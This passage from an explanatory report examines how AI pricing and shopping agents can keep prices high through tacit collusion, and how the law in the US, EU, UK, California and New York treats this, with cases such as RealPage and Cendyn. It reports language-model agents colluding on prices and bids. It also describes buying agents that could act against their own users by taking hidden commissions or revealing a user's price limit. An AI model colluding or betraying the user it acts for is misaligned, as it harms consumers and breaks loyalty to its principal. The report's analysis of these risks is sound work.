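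But this also makes retaliation more damaging, because the rival can win those customers back just as quickly. Calvano and colleagues tested a similar case by making the products identical, so that customers bought only from the cheapest seller. The index fell only slightly and stayed above 0.77.

Easy comparison also helps sellers watch each other. If shops publish prices in a format that buying agents can read, a rival's agent can usually read it too. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces this concern back to research from 1999 on how automated search and repricing link the monitoring of rivals to retaliation. Keppo and colleagues add visibility to their condition. If a rival notices a price cut with probability *ρ*, sellers keep the high price when

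*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *C* + *ρ*(*C* − *N*))

For the two headphone shops, the threshold is 0.29 if the rival notices every price cut and 0.80 if it notices one in ten. Most firms would value next week's dollar at more than 80 cents, so in this model secrecy alone would end the high price only if cuts were very hard to notice. In the experiment, however, hiding one seller's prices from the other reduced the price from 22% to 7% above the competitive level.

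Whether buying agents help may therefore depend on how they buy. An agent that negotiates privately lets a shop offer $170 without its rival finding out. If the agent then shows that offer to the rival to get a better one, it may save its user money today but also reveal the price cut. An agent supplier with millions of users could instead send more customers to the first shop that lowers its price. Keppo and colleagues mention a similar proposal for online marketplaces to display cheaper sellers more prominently.

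More searching might not always lower prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers whose software sets both prices and advertising bids. When searching takes consumers a lot of effort, the programs can learn to bid less for advertising, which lowers sellers' costs and can bring prices below the competitive level. Data from Amazon fit this prediction. If buying agents made searching easy, that benefit might disappear.

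The metal auction is one of the few experiments here in which language models acted as both buyers and sellers. It shows that sellers can collude even when the buyers are AI, but its comparisons changed the sellers' messages and models, so they do not isolate the buyers' effect. A direct test would match the same sellers' agents first with shoppers who check one or two offers, and then with buying agents that check them all.

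### Side deals and joint buying

A buying agent could also work with a seller's agent at its own user's expense, for example by choosing a more expensive shop that pays the agent's supplier a commission. This can happen even when sellers compete fiercely, and a loyal agent would avoid it. In case C, even a loyal agent cannot find a better price, because the sellers' agents have kept all the prices high.

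Shoppers can also lose without a deal of either kind. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated marketplaces that rank products and sellers that describe them. Each side separately learned to exploit buying agents' biases. Together, their strategies harmed consumers more than twice as much as they would have if they had worked independently. Making buying agents harder to manipulate would reduce this harm, but it would not lower a price that every seller charges.

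Joint buying, in which many consumers' agents combine their orders to get a lower price, has the opposite effect. Suppose agents place a joint order for 500 pairs on top of the two shops' usual sales. If the shops split the order at $195, each earns $18,750 from it. A shop that offers $190 and wins the whole order earns $35,000, a gain of $16,250. If retaliation costs that shop $2,975 a week, its rival would have to retaliate for more than five weeks to cancel the gain. Large, occasional orders can therefore tempt a seller to undercut a high price that would hold if consumers made small daily purchases.

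Buyers' agents may also hold prices down without combining their orders. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid against each other in repeated auctions for an item worth the same to both. Competing bidders should each bid the full value and make no profit. When told that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents often bid well below the value and earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value. When told instead that higher bids win more auctions, they earned only 0.6%.

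## Who is liable when agents keep prices high?

In case C, where every shop charges $195 for the headphones instead of the competitive $160, the shopper probably has no claim against anyone. Competition law in the United States, the EU and the UK punishes sellers for coordinating their prices, and it isn't clear that pricing agents are coordinating when they separately arrive at the same high price. The shops could be liable if they had agreed on the price, or if a common software supplier had pooled their confidential data. An American shopper could then claim three times the $35 overcharge.

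### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade, though courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is unlawful *per se*, meaning it is illegal without proof that it harmed the market. Courts judge most other restraints under the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits.

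Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It also bans "concerted practices", a looser form of cooperation that can consist of competitors telling each other their planned prices. The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains the same two bans.

None of these laws stops a seller from watching a rival's public price and matching it. A petrol station can see what the station opposite charges, and a court could hardly order it to ignore that price when setting its own. This gap harmed consumers less when sellers found it hard to keep prices high without talking to each other. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, warned that software can remove this difficulty by coordinating prices and monitoring rivals in real time.

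Conspirators rarely leave a written agreement, so American courts accept indirect evidence. Claimants must show both parallel behavior by the sellers and "plus factors", such as a motive to fix prices or conduct against a seller's own interest. That last factor works poorly for pricing agents, because a seller with no agreement may still keep its price high if it expects its rival to retaliate against a cut. For example, a shop that refuses to cut its price from $195 to $160 for this reason can look suspicious because it gives up $1,225 of profit this week.

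### Four ways to arrive at $195

| How the shops come to charge $195 | Likely legal result |
|---|---|
| The owners agree on $195 and program their agents to charge it | Unlawful in all three jurisdictions |
| The shops use the same pricing supplier | Depends mainly on whether the supplier pools confidential data and what the shops understood about each other |
| Each shop knowingly adopts a tool that tends to align its prices with its rivals' | Unsettled |
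| The agents reach $195 on their own | Probably lawful |

Courts and regulators already hold sellers liable when people agree to fix prices and use software only to carry out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, an American poster seller, pleaded guilty to fixing prices this way with competitors on Amazon's marketplace. A year later the UK's CMA fined Trod, another online poster seller, £163,371 for a similar scheme.

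The second row can involve a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common supplier or intermediary (the hub). American courts treat the arrangement as price fixing only if the competitors also have an understanding with each other, which lawyers call the rim.

### RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Starting in late 2022, tenants sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software let landlords collude. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the settling companies deny wrongdoing and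 that the court has not decided who was right.

The federal government brought its own case in 2024. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes allegations that two RealPage products collected landlords' confidential records of applications, leases and occupancy, and used them to recommend rents to competing landlords. The software also allegedly contained rules called "guardrails", which overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up.

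RealPage settled that case in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reported. The court approved the deal in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). It binds only RealPage, but similar rules for the headphone shops' pricing software would look like this:

| What RealPage must do | The same rule for headphones |
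|---|---|
| Recommend rents without competing landlords' confidential data, with limited exceptions | Price one shop's headphones without the other's unpublished sales or stock figures |
| Train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Train only on old sales records |
| Let landlords reject a recommendation, and accept rents automatically only within settings each landlord chose | Let each shop override the price and choose its own settings for automatic changes |
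| Apply the same limits to decreases as to increases | If the price may rise by up to 5% at a time, let it fall by up to 5% too |

FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins* advises companies that use pricing agents to treat the seven-year settlement as a compliance template. But the settlement lets the software use public prices, so two pricing agents that read each other's prices from the shops' websites could follow every rule in the table and still charge $195.

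### Two hotel cases about the same software

American appeals courts have reached different results in cases about hotels that used pricing software from the same supplier, Cendyn. In the first case, guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had adopted the software over about a decade. The guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other and argued instead that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, had raised room prices.

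Judge Bea (2025) rejected that argument for the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. He reasoned that competing hotels could hire the same market research firm and still have every reason to compete. The licences did not oblige the hotels to follow the recommended prices, and the guests had not alleged that Cendyn shared one hotel's confidential data with another. A hotel could lawfully choose the software even if it knew its rivals used it. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

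Bea's opinion left open two questions that matter for pricing agents: whether sharing confidential data would have changed the result, and whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices. A shop that runs its own agent hasn't given up that control, but one that subscribes to a service and lets it set prices might have.

The other case concerned casino hotels in Atlantic City. Their guests alleged that Cendyn's software processed each hotel's unpublished data along with its competitors', and that the hotels accepted 90% of the software's recommendations. A Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". Casinos had traditionally kept rooms cheap to attract gamblers, but in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

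In July 2026 the Third Circuit ruled that these allegations made an agreement between the hotels plausible, and revived the case. At this stage judges assume the claimants' facts are true, so the court did not find that the hotels had colluded. The hotels pointed out that they had adopted the software up to 14 years apart. The judges replied that a program that keeps learning might begin to enable collusion long after a firm adopts it, once more competitors supply their data. The same reasoning could apply to a shop whose harmless pricing agent receives a more capable model in an update.

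Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit's Atlantic City ruling as the first federal appeals decision to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. The Atlantic City and Las Vegas rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the Atlantic City guests won their appeal on the kind of claim that the Las Vegas guests had dropped. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies the alleged pooling of confidential data as a significant difference between the cases. Even so, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a possible route to Supreme Court review.

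### When sellers know what the software does

Suppose a software company advertises a pricing agent that "ends price wars", and both headphone shops buy it for that reason without speaking to each other. The US Department of Justice addressed a similar situation in a July 2026 filing on a settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge. It argued that landlords who understood that RealPage's software would probably align their prices had agreed with RealPage to align them. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), US enforcement agencies have also argued that an invitation to act together, followed by a contract with a common software supplier, can prove a violation.

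The second argument resembles the one in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema manager sent eight film distributors letters that named all eight and demanded minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each distributor went along knowing that the others had received the same invitation. An advertisement to the whole retail trade is a weaker invitation, and *Gibson* held that knowing about rivals' software is not enough. The theory is also untested in the Willow Bridge case, because the company settled.

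A shop that tells its own agent to "avoid price wars" is in a safer legal position, because an instruction within one firm is not an agreement with another. Fish and colleagues found that such wording does raise prices.

### California and New York

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", a method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The data can be public, so a language model that prices headphones for both shops by reading their websites could qualify. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. FBT Gibbons reads the ban on coercion as a *per se* rule.

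The statute doesn't define coercion. Penalising shops that override a recommendation might count, while only recommending $195 probably wouldn't. AB 325 also makes it easier to sue under California's competition law, because claimants only have to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible and need not rule out that the sellers acted independently. In case C neither shop conspired with or coerced anyone, so the law doesn't help the shopper.

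New York's law covers only residential rents. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that collects data from several landlords, analyses it and recommends prices or other terms. It also covers companies that supply such software, and it makes no exception for public data. The law was due to take effect on 15 December 2025. RealPage sued the state in November, arguing that the ban violates its freedom of speech. A similar law for shops would prohibit a shared pricing service, but not two separate agents that track each other's prices.

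### The EU and the United Kingdom

The EU's main case on this subject is *Eturas* (2016). The operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent participating agencies a message about capping online discounts at 3%, then changed the software to apply the cap. The Court of Justice held that sending the message was not enough to prove that an agency had read it, but that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice. They could rebut the presumption by publicly objecting, reporting the matter to the authorities or systematically giving larger discounts.

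If a pricing supplier told both headphone shops that its agent would no longer go below $195, a shop that read the notice and kept using the agent would be at risk of liability. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors state that a firm can't escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices, because the algorithm remains under the firm's control, much as an employee does.

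The CMA opened an investigation in March 2026 into whether hotel chains had shared sensitive information through a data analytics provider. Pinsent Masons' *CMA examines agentic AI and algorithmic collusion* reports that the CMA also published its views on algorithmic pricing that month. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* reports that the CMA, in its accompanying research on AI agents, warned that agents could collude or exchange information without an explicit agreement between the people behind them. The warning identifies a risk but does not establish that such conduct is already unlawful.

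### Why the shopper in case C probably has no claim

The shops in case C made no agreement. If each runs its own agent and the agents only read public prices, this is parallel pricing. American courts allow it, and EU law lets firms adapt intelligently to what their competitors do.

The FTC can also act against "unfair methods of competition", which need not involve an agreement. It tried to use this power against four makers of petrol additives whose practices, such as announcing price increases in advance, made it easier to keep prices uniform. In 1984 a federal appeals court set aside the FTC's order because the Commission had shown neither collusion nor oppressive conduct.

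The result could change if one agent had written "I'll stay at $195 if you do" and the other had accepted. If the law treats agents as their owners' tools, the messages count as the shops' own, and European authorities would have a strong case for a concerted practice. An American court would have to find a shared commitment even though nobody at either shop knew of the messages. Judges faced a similar problem in the *Quoine* cryptocurrency case, where they had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs make a deal.

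### What the shopper could recover from a cartel

Suppose an email then shows that the two shops had agreed on $195. The shopper's loss is the $35 overcharge. American federal law triples this to $105 and adds legal costs. European and British law give the shopper $35 plus interest. EU law presumes that cartels cause harm, but the claimant still has to show how much.

In the invented market from the pricing example, the shops sell 250 pairs a week at $195. The overcharge is $8,750 a week, or $455,000 a year, and tripling it gives $1,365,000. Another 70 people a week would have bought at $160 but don't buy at $195. They also lose out, but they have no receipt and usually receive nothing.

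Nobody can observe what the price would have been without the cartel, so economists estimate it. Suppose headphones cost $158 before the agreement, both in this market and in a similar one without a cartel. The price then rises to $195 here and to $160 there. The estimated overcharge is

(195 − 158) − (160 − 158) = $35

The estimate is too low if pricing agents have also raised prices in the comparison market. Sellers have another defence, especially important for software, which is that their agents would have reached $180 without any agreement. Damages cover only the effect of the unlawful conduct, so if the sellers are right, the shopper can recover only $15 before tripling.

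Few people would sue over $105, so these claims depend on class actions and on state attorneys general, who can sue on behalf of their residents. In the UK, a representative can bring a claim for everyone in a class of consumers who does not opt out.

### Indirect buyers

To claim damages under federal competition law, an American shopper must also generally have bought directly from a company that broke that law. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Illinois Brick* (1977) because it wanted to avoid working out how much of an overcharge each buyer had absorbed, and it feared that defendants would pay twice for the same loss. If headphone makers fix wholesale prices and raise them by $20, and shops pass on $15 of this to shoppers, the shops can claim the full $20 under federal law and the shoppers can claim nothing.

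Many states, including California and New York, let indirect buyers sue under state law. EU and UK law also allow their claims.

In case C the shopper buys directly from the shop that set the price, so *Illinois Brick* doesn't block the shopper's federal claim. Using an agent doesn't normally change this, because under protocols such as ACP the shop remains the seller. But if an agent supplier bought the headphones and resold them to its user, the supplier would be the direct buyer, and the user could lose the federal claim because of a detail in the terms of service. The RealPage settlement similarly covers tenants who paid their rent directly to an owner or manager.

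### Side deals against the user

A buying agent can also collude with a seller against its own user. For example, the more expensive shop in case B might secretly pay the agent's supplier a $9.50 commission. If the supplier owes its user loyalty, English law treats this payment as a bribe. The shopper can undo the purchase, or claim either the $9.50 or the $50 loss, but not both. The shop and the supplier are each liable, and the shopper doesn't have to prove that the payment influenced the choice. American law similarly lets a principal sue someone who knowingly helps an agent be disloyal, and many states make commercial bribery a crime.

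Most suppliers of AI shopping agents probably don't owe the shopper a duty of loyalty. In *Hopcraft*, a case about car dealers' commissions, the UK Supreme Court held that a civil claim for bribery depends on such a duty. If the supplier doesn't owe one, the shopper must rely on the supplier's promises and on the rules against hidden commissions.

Bribery law fits even less well when the seller gives the buying agent's supplier nothing that a court could call a bribe. If the supplier rewards the agent for closing deals quickly, for example, the agent might learn to reveal the user's price limit and accept whatever the seller asks. The user would then lose money in much the same way as if the seller had paid the supplier.

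Competition law adds little here, because the shop and the agent supplier are not competitors. It could matter if a supplier passed one seller's private offers to another. A buyer who says "the other shop offered me $170" is bargaining normally, but if sellers gave the supplier their planned prices so that it would pass them on to rivals, the supplier would be the hub of a cartel.

### Joint buying

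Consumers who combine their orders face little legal risk. EU and UK competition rules apply to businesses, not to people buying for private use. The Sherman Act has no such exemption, but a group of households ordering 500 pairs of headphones has too little market power for a court to object.

The agent supplier is a business, so its size matters. American courts usually judge joint purchasing under the rule of reason. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), which *Gibson* discusses, office supply shops had expelled a member from their buying cooperative. The Supreme Court did not treat the expulsion as automatically illegal and asked whether the cooperative had market power. Under the Commission's guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to restrict competition if the buyers' combined share is at most 15% in each market where they buy or sell.

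A supplier can also cite *Kartell v. Blue Shield* (1984), in which a federal appeals court allowed a health insurer to bargain for low doctors' fees on behalf of its members. If joint orders lower the price of the headphones from $195 to $160, they only restore the competitive price. A supplier with most of the market might push the price so low that sellers stop offering some products, which would give regulators more reason to intervene.

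Rival agent suppliers run a much greater risk if they agree with each other. If two of them agreed not to let their agents pay more than $150 for headphones, they could count as a buyers' cartel, which can be unlawful *per se* in the United States. Lower prices for their users would not be a reliable defence.

### Could the law reach high prices without an agreement?

Some economists and legislators want the law to cover more than agreements. One approach is to ban certain algorithms. A ban on using competitors' confidential data, as in the RealPage settlement, places little burden on honest sellers but does not cover case C. A ban on responding to competitors' public prices would cover case C, but would also stop a shop from offering $190 after seeing a rival's $195 price.

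Another approach is to test pricing agents before sellers use them. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed a legal ban on programs that keep prices high by rewarding and punishing rivals. He suggested that authorities could test for this by feeding data to the program. The forced price cuts in Tran and Yu's experiment show how such a test might work.

The hard part is deciding which responses are unlawful. In that experiment, GPT-5.2 matched its rival's price cut in full. If regulators prohibit full matching, they also prohibit the common promise to match any competitor's price. If they prohibit only cuts deeper than the rival's, GPT-5.2's response would be allowed, even though the expectation that a rival will match every cut can be enough to keep prices high. Testing an agent before use can also miss behaviour that appears only after an update or against a different opponent.

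Legislators could instead presume an agreement and make sellers disprove it. A bill that US Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2024 and again in 2025 would do this when competitors share confidential information through a pricing algorithm. A wider presumption, covering any sellers whose agents charge similar high prices, would apply to case C but also to many innocent sellers. Suppose agents keep prices high in 50 of 1,000 markets, and a screening method flags 90% of those markets and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 45 markets correctly and 95 wrongly, so in about two thirds of the flagged markets, sellers who had done nothing unusual would have to defend themselves.

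Mistakes of this kind matter less if the consequence is an order to change the software rather than triple damages. In the UK, the CMA can already investigate a market whose features harm competition and order changes without finding that anyone broke the law. It could require the headphone shops to change how their agents respond to price cuts, but the shopper who had already paid $195 would get nothing back.
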